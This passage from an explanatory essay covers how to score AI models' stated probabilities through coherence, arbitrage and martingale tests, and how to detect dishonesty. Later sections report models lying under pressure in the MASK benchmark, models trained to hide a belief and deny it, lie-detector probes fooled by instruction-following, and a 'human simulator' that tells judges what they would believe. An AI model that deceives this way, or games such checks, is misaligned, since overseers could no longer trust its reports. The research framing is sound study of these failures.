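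Listing how often past returns had fallen in each range made the model's forecasts more coherent, but telling the model to count the returns itself made the forecasts much less coherent. Naming the company and adding a news headline also increased the contradictions. Randomness explained little of the incoherence, since 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five runs, and averaging the runs helped only modestly.

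*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion, finding that most models already gave reliable answers about markets whose outcomes exclude one another or are nested, meaning that one outcome implies another. This may be compatible with Andrews and Sarkar's findings, because they measured much smaller contradictions and asked every question in a separate session. In a different test, Matta, Naphade and Zou's *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models gave lower confidence to logically easier questions 31% of the time, which is like being surer of the exact day of an event than of the year. Common methods of improving calibration left these contradictions unchanged.

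### Questions that settle in 2027, 2030 and 2035

Andrews and Sarkar could run the same test on events years away. They asked for the probability that a share's return on a single day 2, 5 or 10 years after the original date would fall in each range. The average arbitrage profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077 respectively, each more than three times the next-day figure.

The differences between the three horizons are small enough to be due to chance, so there is no sign that contradictions grow as the forecast extends from two years to ten. The gap between these results and the next-day result may be partly due to wording, because the longer-term questions included several extra conditions, such as assuming the share was still listed.

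This experiment scores forecasts about 2035 while it is still 2026, and scorers want the same kind of early score for claims about much stronger AI models. However, the evidence linking coherence to accuracy comes only from next-day forecasts. Nobody can tell until 2035 whether the models with fewer contradictions about that year are also more accurate about it.

### Ten checks from 2024

An earlier study, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024), compared coherence with accuracy on ordinary forecasting questions. It tested models that are now out of date, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's early reasoning models. The study used 242 settled questions from Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a language model wrote from news articles. Another model combined these into groups of logically related questions, and the tested models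 answered each question separately.

Paleka and colleagues' arbitrage measure, unlike Andrews and Sarkar's, gives more weight to contradictions near 0% and 100%, because the bettor trades with a market maker whose prices move as she trades, following the logarithmic score. If an assistant gives a model an 89% chance of being safe and a 1% chance of being unsafe, the total is 10 points short of 100%. If it gives 50% and 60%, the total is 10 points over. Andrews and Sarkar's measure is 0.05 in both cases, while Paleka and colleagues' is 0.057 in the first and 0.010 in the second. The heavier penalty seems right when a developer is deciding whether to deploy a model, because the first pair of answers implies a risk of both 11% and 1%, which call for very different decisions.

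The table lists the ten checks, with P, Q and R standing for claims. A positive correlation means that forecasters who broke the rule more badly also tended to have worse Brier scores. The third column shows whether someone who answers 50% to everything would pass the check.

| Check | What must hold | Does always saying 50% pass? | Correlation, forecasting-site questions | Correlation, news questions |
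|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P and "not P" add up to 100% | Yes | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | The same claim in other words gets the same probability | Yes | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If P implies Q, Q is at least as likely as P | Yes | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | P plus Q equals "P or Q" plus "P and Q" | Yes | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | "P and Q" is no likelier than either claim, and at least P plus Q minus 100% | Yes | 0.68 | 0.54 |
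| Or | "P or Q" is at least as likely as either claim, and no likelier than their sum | Yes | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | "P or Q" equals P plus "Q but not P" | No | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P times "Q if P" equals "P and Q" | No | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Two-step conditional | P times "Q if P" times "R if P and Q" equals "all three" | No | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P equals the average of "P if Q" and "P if not Q", weighted by the chance of Q and of "not Q" | Yes | 0.20 | −0.11 |

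A forecaster who always says 50% passes seven of the ten checks. They fail a conditional check because, if a method has a 50% chance of passing a first test and a 50% chance of passing a second if it passes the first, its chance of passing both has to be 25%. The two conditional checks also had the strongest correlations with accuracy on both sets of questions. This makes sense, since a forecaster who always gives the same answer fails both, unless that answer is 0% or 100%. But the "and" check also had fairly high correlations, even though any unchanging answer passes it.

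The low and negative figures deserve little weight. The study had at most 15 forecasters, and several were the same model with different prompts. Even with 15 independent forecasters, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.51 in magnitude to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level.

Part of the link between consistency and accuracy exists because better models do better on both. For comparison, Paleka and colleagues checked how well the forecasters' error rates on a general-knowledge test predicted their Brier scores. The correlations were 0.55 on the forecasting-site questions and 0.38 on the news questions. All the consistency checks together, scored with the arbitrage measure, did only slightly better, at 0.62 and 0.49. The best individual checks predicted Brier scores much better than the general-knowledge test did, but the researchers identified them after seeing the results.

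Even the reasoning models of the time often contradicted themselves. On the forecasting-site questions, OpenAI's o1-mini broke the negation rule in 58% of cases by at least as much as someone who gives an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance. Paleka and colleagues also released 3,000 consistency checks on questions that settle by 2028. After that, researchers can test whether consistency predicted accuracy over several years.

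### Does removing contradictions improve forecasts?

Removing the contradictions usually improves the probabilities a little. If the assistant in the first example changes its 70% and 45% to 62.5% and 37.5%, the sum of its two Brier scores falls by 0.011 whether the method works or fails. Moving any incoherent set of probabilities to the nearest coherent set always improves the total Brier score, but the guaranteed gain can be tiny. An arbitrage profit of 0.20 on Andrews and Sarkar's 14 events guarantees an improvement of only about 0.006 in the average score.

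The guarantee also covers only the total, and the user may care about just one of the questions. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The second event implies the first, so it can't be more likely. The nearest coherent answer is 45% for both. If the true chances are 40% and 30%, the forecaster's first probability was right, and the correction makes it wrong.

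Paleka and colleagues tried to build a better forecaster by removing contradictions. Their system asked GPT-4o mini a question and some logically related ones, then replaced its answers with the consistent probabilities a bettor would use to exploit the contradictions. For example, if the model gave 70% to a claim and 40% to a paraphrase of it, the system answered 55.5%. This made the model more consistent on the rule the system enforced, and repeating the procedure up to four times helped further. But it didn't reliably improve consistency on other rules or the accuracy of the forecasts. The researchers warned that a model trained for consistency could learn to score well on the checks without forecasting better.

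Yuan and colleagues had more success by letting a second model read the reasoning behind each forecast. They worked in three steps:

1. For each question from ForecastBench, a model wrote related ones, such as its opposite, the alternative outcomes, and stricter or looser versions. A group had about seven questions on average.
2. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 searched the web and answered every question separately, giving a probability and its reasons.
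3. A smaller model read the whole group and gave new probabilities. The researchers had trained it to improve the Brier score on settled questions, avoid contradictions and stay close to the first forecasts.

On 1,587 later questions, the average Brier score improved from 0.152 to 0.138. The researchers then removed parts of the method and tried simpler alternatives. In the table, negative numbers are improvements on the original forecasts. The third column covers outcomes whose probabilities should add up to 100%, and the fourth covers cases where a stricter event gets a higher probability than a looser one.

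| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in errors in totals | Change in errors of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| No penalty for contradictions in training | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| No access to the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Average of ten forecasts of the same question | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Move to the nearest coherent probabilities | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
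| Tell GPT-5.1 to make the forecasts coherent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

Penalizing contradictions made the model's forecasts more consistent but no more accurate. Removing access to the reasoning took away most of the gain in accuracy but barely changed consistency. The two methods that removed every contradiction were among the least accurate in the table, and one was less accurate than doing nothing. Most of the improvement in accuracy therefore came from the evidence in the reasoning and from training on settled questions. This training needs known outcomes, so a scorer couldn't repeat it using only claims that never settle.

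One result shows how a contradiction can expose a weakness. GPT-5.1's Brier score was 0.152 on the original questions but 0.176 when the same questions asked whether the event would *not* happen. The facts and outcomes were the same, so the negative wording alone made the forecasts worse.

Training for accuracy seems to improve coherence more reliably than training for coherence improves accuracy. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that training a small model on forecasting questions cut its violations of Paleka and colleagues' checks by 15%, although the training didn't target consistency. Its errors on the "and" check fell by 75%, but its errors on negation increased. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, too, training without a penalty for contradictions removed about half of the errors in totals.

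Andrews proposes adding the arbitrage profit to a model's training as a penalty. Developers could generate any number of questions without human marking, and have another model search for those most likely to expose contradictions. The penalty would also cover contradictions between different wordings of the same question. Andrews presents this as an addition to other training and doesn't test it.

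### Coherent and wrong

The easiest way to avoid contradictions is to be certain of a single scenario. Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who is sure that every share price will rise by exactly 150%. She gives every event in that scenario 100% and every other event 0%, so nobody can make a Dutch book against her. An assistant that is certain every alignment method will work is just as coherent. If half of the methods fail, its Brier score is 0.50, worse than the 0.25 it would get by always saying 50%.

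A test of all 14 share-return events would expose the forecaster who always says 50%, because her probabilities for the four separate ranges would add up to 200%. Her arbitrage profit would be 0.25, worse than any model's in the study. But she could reduce it to zero without learning anything about shares, by giving 25% to each range, 50% to any two and 75% to any three.

Ranking assistants by coherence can also put the worse one first. Suppose a method has a 40% chance of working. One assistant gives it a 90% chance of working and a 10% chance of failing, which is coherent but out by 50 points on both. Another gives 50% and 10%. Its arbitrage profit is 0.20, yet it is out by only 10 points on the first figure and no worse on the second. Coherence can't distinguish an honest assistant from a dishonest one either, because one that privately holds 40% can say 90% and 10% without contradicting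 itself. (Researchers have also used consistency to look for beliefs inside a model, which is a different use from scoring its stated probabilities.)

Finally, the test works only if the scorer knows how the claims are related. With ranges of share returns, the relations follow from arithmetic. When a model writes the related questions, someone has to check them, and Yuan and colleagues found no errors in a sample of 150 groups that had passed an automatic check. Claims about alignment are harder to relate. An assistant might give a method a 70% chance of working and a 45% chance of failing because it counts a method that works on some tasks and fails on others as both. Its answers would then be compatible. The scorer can prevent this ambiguity by defining "work" and "fail" before she asks, but such definitions are missing for claims that experts have no agreed way to settle.

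## What should an assistant's probability do as evidence arrives?

An assistant's probability should change as evidence arrives, but the expected change should always be zero. Suppose an assistant gives a training method a 70% chance of keeping the next model honest, and a test result is due tomorrow. If the assistant expected the result to raise that probability to 75% on average, it would already have reason to say 75% today. Statisticians call this the martingale property. It extends coherence from probabilities stated at one time to probabilities stated over time. A scorer can check it before anyone knows the answer, because the check uses only the assistant's own probabilities.

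The assistant can still know whether its probability is more likely to rise or fall. Suppose a test gives the right verdict 80% of the time, whether or not the method works. An assistant that is 70% confident the method works should expect a favourable result with probability 0.62 (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2), which would raise its confidence to about 90%. An unfavourable result has probability 0.38 and would lower its confidence to about 37%. A rise is more likely, but a fall would be larger, so the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 70%.

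### Movement and uncertainty

Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin (2021) turned this property into a test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability p, and uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For someone who updates correctly, average movement equals the average fall in uncertainty, whatever kind of evidence arrives.

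The proof takes one line of algebra. If a probability changes from p to q, its movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

Since q equals p on average, the right-hand side averages zero. It is positive when the probability moves back towards 50% and negative when it moves away, so excess movement means that the probability moves back towards 50% too often.

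Suppose an assistant's probability for a claim goes from 50% to 80%, back to 50%, up to 80% again, and finally to 100% when the claim proves true.

| Change | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 80% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 80% to 50% | 0.09 | −0.09 | 0.18 |
| 50% to 80% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 80% to 100% | 0.04 | 0.16 | −0.12 |
| Total | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

By the time the claim settled, the assistant's probability had moved 24% more than its uncertainty had fallen. A scorer can compare the two before the last step, when movement was 0.27 and uncertainty had fallen by 0.09.

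### Why one sequence proves nothing

An assistant that updates perfectly could produce this sequence. It starts at 50%, sees three independent tests that are each right 80% of the time, and then learns the answer. The sequence results when the claim is true and the tests return "true", "false" and "true". The table lists every possible outcome.

| What the three tests show | Chance | Total movement |
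|---|---|---|
| All three are right | 51.2% | 0.11 |
| Only the last is wrong | 12.8% | 0.17 |
| Only the first or only the second is wrong | 25.6% | 0.31 |
| Only the last is right | 3.2% | 0.77 |
| Only the first or only the second is right | 6.4% | 0.91 |
| All three are wrong | 0.8% | 1.08 |

The average, weighted by these chances, is 0.25, as the theorem requires. But no single row equals 0.25, and a perfect reasoner moves by 0.31 or more 36% of the time, so a scorer can tell good updating from bad only by averaging over many claims. If an assistant moves 20% too much on claims like these, the scorer needs about 130 independent claims for an 80% chance of noticing, and more if the claims are related.

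A single extreme sequence of probabilities can be enough to suggest that an assistant is updating incorrectly. In the 2019 working paper version of their article, Augenblick and Rabin prove that a correct reasoner who starts at 50% will have total movement above about 2.07 at most 5% of the time. An assistant would have to switch between 50% and 80% more than 20 times to reach that figure.

No such limit exists for too little movement. Suppose a laboratory monitors a model for 100 days, and the assistant gives it a 50% chance of finishing without a failure. Each day without a failure raises the probability slightly. If the model finishes without one, total movement is only 0.003, although uncertainty has fallen by 0.25. The assistant has updated correctly, even though it looks stubborn. In the other half of cases, the model fails, the probability drops to zero in one step, and movement averages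 0.50.

### People, an algorithm and betting markets

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014 and revised their probabilities as news arrived. Movement was 20% greater than the fall in uncertainty. When the researchers left out the final outcomes, as a scorer would have to do with unsettled claims, the excess was 32%. Among forecasters who made more assessments than average, those with more excess movement in the first half of a year also tended to have more in the second half, with a correlation of 0.71.

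Careless reporting also inflates movement, but Augenblick and Rabin calculate that random errors would need a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, for someone at 50%, to explain the result. They consider errors that large implausible. The organisers paid the volunteers for taking part, not for accuracy, which may have made them less careful.

Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make?*, found a far larger excess in a representative survey of wage expectations, where average movement was 518% of the average fall in uncertainty. Their simulations suggest that measurement error alone is unlikely to explain the excess.

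The baseball website Fangraphs erred slightly the other way. Over 11,753 games, its estimates of each team's chance of winning moved 7% less than they should have. Augenblick and Rabin note that its algorithm is still well calibrated, so the movement test can find faults that a calibration test misses. An extreme case is an assistant that ignores earlier tests and reports only what the latest one implies, 80% or 20%. If half the claims are true, it is perfectly calibrated, but over ten tests its movement averages 1.13 while its uncertainty falls by only 0.09.

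Prices on the betting exchange Betfair came closest to passing. Across 286,257 sporting contracts they moved 4.6% too much, or 1.2% after the researchers removed very small trades. Prices moved too much early on and too little later, so the average hides some of the error. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, by Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), reports a related pattern in an experiment and in betting and financial markets: people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence.

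*When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (2026) finds that prices on the prediction market Kalshi underreact during games. When a statistical estimate of each team's chances changed, prices adjusted only partly within a minute, and the shortfall predicted how they would drift over the next five minutes. Unlike the movement test, this method needs an outside estimate of the right probability.

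### Does a model's first opinion predict where its reasoning goes?

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested language models for entrenchment, the tendency to become surer of whatever they thought at the start. They compared a model's probability at one point in its reasoning with the change that followed, and fitted a straight line across many questions. The slope of that line, the Martingale Score, is zero for a correct reasoner, positive for an entrenched one and negative for one that tends to move back from its earlier view. With a score of 0.10, a claim at 80% gains an average of 6 percentage points relative to a claim at 20% over the next step of reasoning.

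The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, on contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and on whether a conference would accept a paper given its reviews. Each model either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of itself. The researchers told it to think critically, told it to stick to its initial view, or gave it neither instruction. GPT-4o then read the reasoning and judged what probability each step expressed.

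With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of 54 combinations of model, instruction and subject had positive scores. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for contested opinions. The instructions had the intended effect on forecasting questions, where the average was 0.018 when models were told to think critically, 0.031 with no instruction and 0.062 when they were told to stick to their initial view. They had no such consistent effect on the other two subjects. In debates about forecasts, 12 of the 18 scores were negative and none differed significantly from zero, so the entrenchment may depend on how a model reasons.

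Entrenched models also forecast worse. Always saying 50% earns a Brier score of 0.25. Combinations with an entrenchment score near zero did slightly better than that, and those with a score around 0.04 did worse. The link held after the researchers allowed for differences between models and instructions. They did not establish the link for paper reviews, and they suspect that acceptance decisions are too noisy to serve as an answer key. They had no answer key for the contested opinions, which showed the most entrenchment.

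A positive Martingale Score can result from a poorly calibrated first answer rather than biased reasoning. Suppose an assistant's quick answers are too cautious. It first gives 60% or 40%, then works through the evidence and moves to 80% or 20% respectively, and those final figures are calibrated. Its Brier score improves from 0.20 to 0.16, but its Martingale Score is very high because the first answer predicts the direction of each change. A high score means that the first and last probabilities are inconsistent, but finding out which was wrong requires questions with known answers.

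### Models that react too much to new data

The models in that study mostly thought further about information they already had. *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when new results arrive. Five models, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose small batches of experiments over ten rounds, trying to find the best protein, catalyst or reaction conditions. Another model read their reasoning and estimated how likely they thought each option, such as a particular solvent, was to be part of the best combination. These estimates had a correlation of 0.76 with the experiments the models went on to choose.

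Every model overreacted on every dataset where the researchers could measure beliefs. In every round, belief movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty and the Martingale Score was negative. The first results moved the probabilities about three times as much as later ones. Hiding the chemical names and descriptions, which removed most of what the models could know beforehand, made little difference. Akke and colleagues suggest that the two studies disagree because models with strong prior opinions become entrenched when they get no new data, but abandon those opinions after a few noisy results.

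They also found that random error in reading the probabilities makes a perfect reasoner look overreactive. If each stated probability is off by about 5 points at random, the error adds 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 of spurious movement to every change. Over ten changes that adds 0.05, a fifth of the 0.25 total movement that a correct reasoner starting from 50% should show. The error also pushes the Martingale Score below zero, since a lower figure will usually follow one that is too high by chance.

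Akke and colleagues correct the score by relating each change to the probability from the round before the change began, whose error is unrelated to the errors in the change. For movement, they estimate the spurious part and subtract it. In a simulation of a perfect reasoner, these corrections moved the Martingale Score from −0.035 to 0.002 and the excess movement from 0.024 to −0.001. The models still overreacted after the corrections. The same bias can't explain He and colleagues' positive scores, because it lowers the score. The corrections assume that errors in different rounds are unrelated, which is false if the judge misreads the same model the same way every time.

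Other studies compare a model's updates with those that Bayes' theorem prescribes. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes a 2024 result by Falck and colleagues in which language models violated the martingale property in simple artificial tasks. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger and more capable models updated more consistently with the theorem. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models started out approximately right, but their updates got worse as the games went on. The last two studies measure the correlation between actual and prescribed updates, which can miss errors in the size of updates, because a model that always moved half as far as it should would still get a perfect correlation.

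AI forecasters now produce the records these tests need. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, the computer scientist Kevin Murphy (2026) describes one that restates its probability and lists the evidence for and against at each step of a search. Keeping this running summary improved its Brier Index by 3.0 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 with Gemini 3 Flash, but not with GPT-5.4. Murphy cautions that the forecaster's updates may not meet the conditions for proper Bayesian reasoning. A version that explicitly calculated each update from the model's own estimates of the strength of the evidence made less accurate forecasts, possibly because those estimates were poor.

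*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) trained a forecaster with a penalty for changes in probability that the evidence didn't support. On 126 questions, all 26 of its forecasts with more than 90% confidence were right. A forecaster who was right 90% of the time would get all 26 right about 6% of the time, and the training also rewarded other things, so the result is weak evidence about the penalty's effect.

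### What passes the test

The movement test and the Martingale Score detect much the same faults, but their results have opposite signs. The table shows one step for an assistant that assigns a probability of 80% to half of its claims and 20% to the rest.

| What happens to the probabilities | Average change | Martingale Score | Movement minus fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| They follow the evidence correctly | 0 | 0 | 0 |
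| 80% becomes 83% and 20% becomes 17% (entrenchment) | 0 | 0.10 | −0.018 |
| 80% becomes 77% and 20% becomes 23% (overreaction) | 0 | −0.10 | 0.018 |
| 80% becomes 85% and 20% becomes 25% (growing optimism) | +5 points | 0 | 0 |
| They never change | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An assistant that grows more hopeful about every claim the longer a user talks to it could therefore pass both tests. The scorer can catch this by also checking the average change in probability, if she words every claim so that "true" is the hopeful answer.

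Nothing in the table detects an assistant that never changes its probability. When a claim settles, the final jump to 0% or 100% counts as movement, so the test works like a calibration check. For example, if the assistant always says 70% and only half the claims prove true, movement exceeds the fall in uncertainty by 0.08. Claims that never settle have no final jump, so an assistant that ignores all evidence gets a perfect result. This matters because He and colleagues suggest using the Martingale Score as a training objective. They propose checking whether the Brier score also improves, but that requires settled questions.

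A bad starting point is also hard to detect. Augenblick and Rabin simulated reasoners who began at 60% when they should have begun at 50%, and then updated correctly. With 100 sequences, the movement test flagged them 6% of the time, barely above the 5% false alarm rate. A check on the average change flagged them 52% of the time, because the evidence in the simulation was strong enough to pull the probabilities back towards the truth.

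An assistant's probability can move correctly as evidence arrives and still be wrong. Suppose an assistant is 90% sure that a method that works on today's models will also work on much stronger ones, when the evidence justifies only 30%. It gives the method a 50% chance of working on today's models, so its probability for the stronger ones is 0.9 × 50% = 45%. As results on today's models arrive, it updates the 50% correctly and multiplies by 0.9 each time. Its probability for the stronger models is always three times too high, but on average its change is zero and its movement matches the fall in uncertainty. Tests of those two properties won't reveal the error until someone tries the method on a stronger model.

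## Can an assistant score well on all these tests and still be dishonest?

Yes, because the scores so far measure only the confidence the assistant states. To catch an assistant that is 40% confident but says 90%, the scorer has to measure the 40% separately. Researchers have tried three ways to do this: asking the model again when it has no reason to mislead, counting how often it repeats an answer, and reading its internal activity.

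### Asking again without the pressure

In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), Ren, Agarwal and colleagues compared what models claim under pressure with what they claim without it. Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test has three steps:

1. A prompt puts the model in a situation that rewards a false answer, such as drafting a press statement.
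2. The researchers ask about the same fact neutrally, three times. For yes-or-no facts they add two related questions. If the answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief.
3. Another model works out what each answer claims, and a program compares them. The model has lied if its claim under pressure differs from its belief.

A model that is mistaken about the poverty rate and sticks to its mistake hasn't lied, so the comparison doesn't need ground truth.

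Among ten leading models of the time, the share of examples on which the model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but were less honest (−0.60). Newer models do much better, with top scores of about 96% on the public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *MASK*. But that score is the share of examples on which the model didn't lie, so a model that evaded every question would score 100%. Evasive answers and cases where the model had no stable belief make up 25% to 35% of the total. A model that lies on 4% of examples and falls into those categories on 30% has stated its belief on only 66%.

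The method assumes that the neutral answer is what the model believes, so an assistant that gives the same false answer with and without pressure passes as honest. It also assumes that pressure changes only what the model claims. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt this. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent whom the President asks about a possible security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure, but it wrote the reply like a scene from a novel, describing its own rigid posture. MASK would count this as a lie, although the model may have thought it was writing fiction. Smith and colleagues also found cases where a prompt seemed to change the belief itself. Gemini models told that they were Qwen, a rival model, were very hard to convince otherwise.

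Ren and colleagues checked their automatic labels against human labels for 150 examples, and the two agreed 86.4% of the time. When they asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had told the truth, its answers matched the labels 83.6% of the time. It is less clear that the score measures a general tendency to deceive. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) found no significant correlation between MASK's lying rate and how often models faked compliance with a request (r = −0.27, p = 0.49). Those figures imply a sample of about nine models, which could easily be too small to detect a real link. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared 12 models' MASK scores with their success as impostors in a game of deception, but does not claim that one predicts the other.

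A scorer could apply the same idea to probabilities. Suppose an assistant gives a training method a 40% chance of working when a stranger asks, and 90% when the user mentions having spent two years on it. Two years of work might be weak evidence that the method is promising, enough to justify a few extra points but hardly 50. But Ren and colleagues deliberately left out subjective and widely debated questions, so their results don't show how models behave on disputed claims about alignment.

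### Comparing stated confidence with repetition

A second approach measures a model's confidence by its consistency. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) calls a model's uncertainty faithful if the confidence it expresses matches its intrinsic confidence, which is low when the model is likely to give conflicting answers. A common score, described in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026), is 1 minus the average gap between expressed and intrinsic confidence. If an assistant sounds 90% sure of a claim but makes it in only 60% of fresh attempts, it scores 0.70 on that claim. A perfect match scores 1, and expressed confidence unrelated to intrinsic confidence scores 0.5.

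Models often do badly when they have to give a number, which is what scoring rules require. The model tested in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of uncertain cases when it answered in words, 27% when it could abstain, and 80% when it had to choose a number. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Citing earlier work, it argues that the models contain information about whether they are right, but that their stated numbers don't reflect it. If so, the models are failing to express their estimates accurately, which doesn't suggest that they intend to mislead.

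Repetition is a questionable measure of belief, though. An assistant that is 70% confident that a method will work may answer "yes" every time, because "yes" is its best guess. The test would then treat it as 100% confident, and its honest report of 70% would lose 0.30. A model trained to tell a particular lie would also repeat it every time, and if it claimed to be certain, it would score a perfect 1.

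A model may give the same true answer every time without holding it firmly. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that the model Qwen3 had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer, its accuracy fell to 33.8%. Some of that fall may be reasonable, since a person might also reconsider if several colleagues disagreed. But the model's answers held up better when it also knew related facts. In one set of tests, accuracy fell by 17.6% on the questions where it knew those facts best, and by 28.8% where it knew them worst. A scorer who wants to measure belief should therefore ask about related claims as well as repeating the question.

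### Reading beliefs from internal activity

Both methods so far rely on what the model writes. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid this reliance by using a probe, a simple formula that turns a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text) into a prediction.

For each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", they wrote one version answered "Yes" and one answered "No". They recorded the activations for each version and removed the average difference between "Yes" and "No" endings. They then fitted a probe that gave the two versions probabilities p₁ and p₂ of being true. The probe never saw the correct answers. Its only goal was to minimize

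(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + (the smaller of p₁ and p₂)²

The first term is the coherence rule that the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 100%. The second stops the probe from assigning 50% to everything.

Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on the correct answers. The most relevant test for honesty put wrongly answered questions before each new one. This cut the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy stayed about the same (82.1% before and 83.8% after). Most of the other models weren't misled, so this evidence comes mainly from UnifiedQA.

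The formula isn't suited to uncertain claims because it pushes a reasonable 70% towards certainty. A probe that gives 70% to a claim and 30% to its negation is coherent but gets a penalty of 0.09, while one that gives 100% and 0% gets none. The formula also doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". Burns and colleagues used the known answers to decide this in their tests, although they describe a way to do without them.

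Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) raised a more basic objection in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. They proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies the formula perfectly. For example, a probe could give the "Yes" version 100% if the question has more than ten words and 0% otherwise, and give the "No" version the opposite. The two always add up to 100% and the smaller is always zero, so the penalty is zero, even though the probe's output depends only on the question's length.

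The theorem shows that such probes exist but not that fitting would find them, so Farquhar and colleagues tested this. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The methods that had previously identified positive reviews now did no better than chance, and often detected which word was added instead. In another experiment, the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. With a model trained to follow instructions, the researchers had to repeat her opinion several times to get an equally clear result.

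More recent detectors learn from labelled examples of lies. In *Did you lie?* (June 2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving tested four of them at the UK's AI Security Institute. Three used a model's activations or the probabilities it gave to its answers, and the fourth was another AI that read the model's written reasoning. On lies the models were prompted to tell, the first three had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85, where 0.5 is chance.

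The researchers then trained models to hide something. One assumed that its user was a woman and used feminine forms when translating her sentences into French, but denied knowing her gender if she asked. On models like this, the first three detectors' scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. The AI that read the reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only examples in which the hidden belief was visible in the reasoning. Cooney and colleagues point out that researchers can label an answer as a lie only if they have already detected the belief it contradicts, so their tests can include only lies that some method can detect.

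Probes can also learn to detect something that tends to accompany the truth instead of truth itself. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked a model for 7 + 6 with the answer in square brackets. They compared "[11]", which is wrong but follows the instruction, with "(13)", which is right but doesn't. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes usually rated the wrong answer as more truthful, apparently because they had learned to detect whether an answer followed instructions. The remaining probe got another test exactly backwards.

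Researchers also had models answer as characters such as a flat-earther. Cooney and colleagues' probe ranked true answers above false ones 90% of the time when the true answers came from the ordinary assistant. That fell to 33% when the researchers placed both answers after instructions to play the flat-earther or a similar character. A new probe, trained on examples that separate truth from obedience, reached 98%. Its designers expect that more such confusions exist and that their probe may fail on them.

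### Reporting what the judges would believe

The experiment with Alice resembles a problem that Paul Christiano and colleagues raised in their 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarises the problem as a model that may internally track what is true while fitting its answers to what its evaluator can observe. The 2021 report contrasts a "direct translator", which reports the model's knowledge, with a "human simulator", which reports what a human judge would conclude from the evidence she can see.

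Suppose developers train an assistant on 1,000 claims marked by human judges, who are right about 980 and fooled by a flawed experiment in each of the other 20. A direct translator that knows every answer and states it with certainty is marked wrong on those 20, so its average Brier score is 0.02. A human simulator scores a perfect zero, so training on the marks favours the simulator. If the developers find and remove the 20 mistakes, the two tie and the training record gives no way to tell them apart, although they will disagree about the next flawed experiment that fools people.

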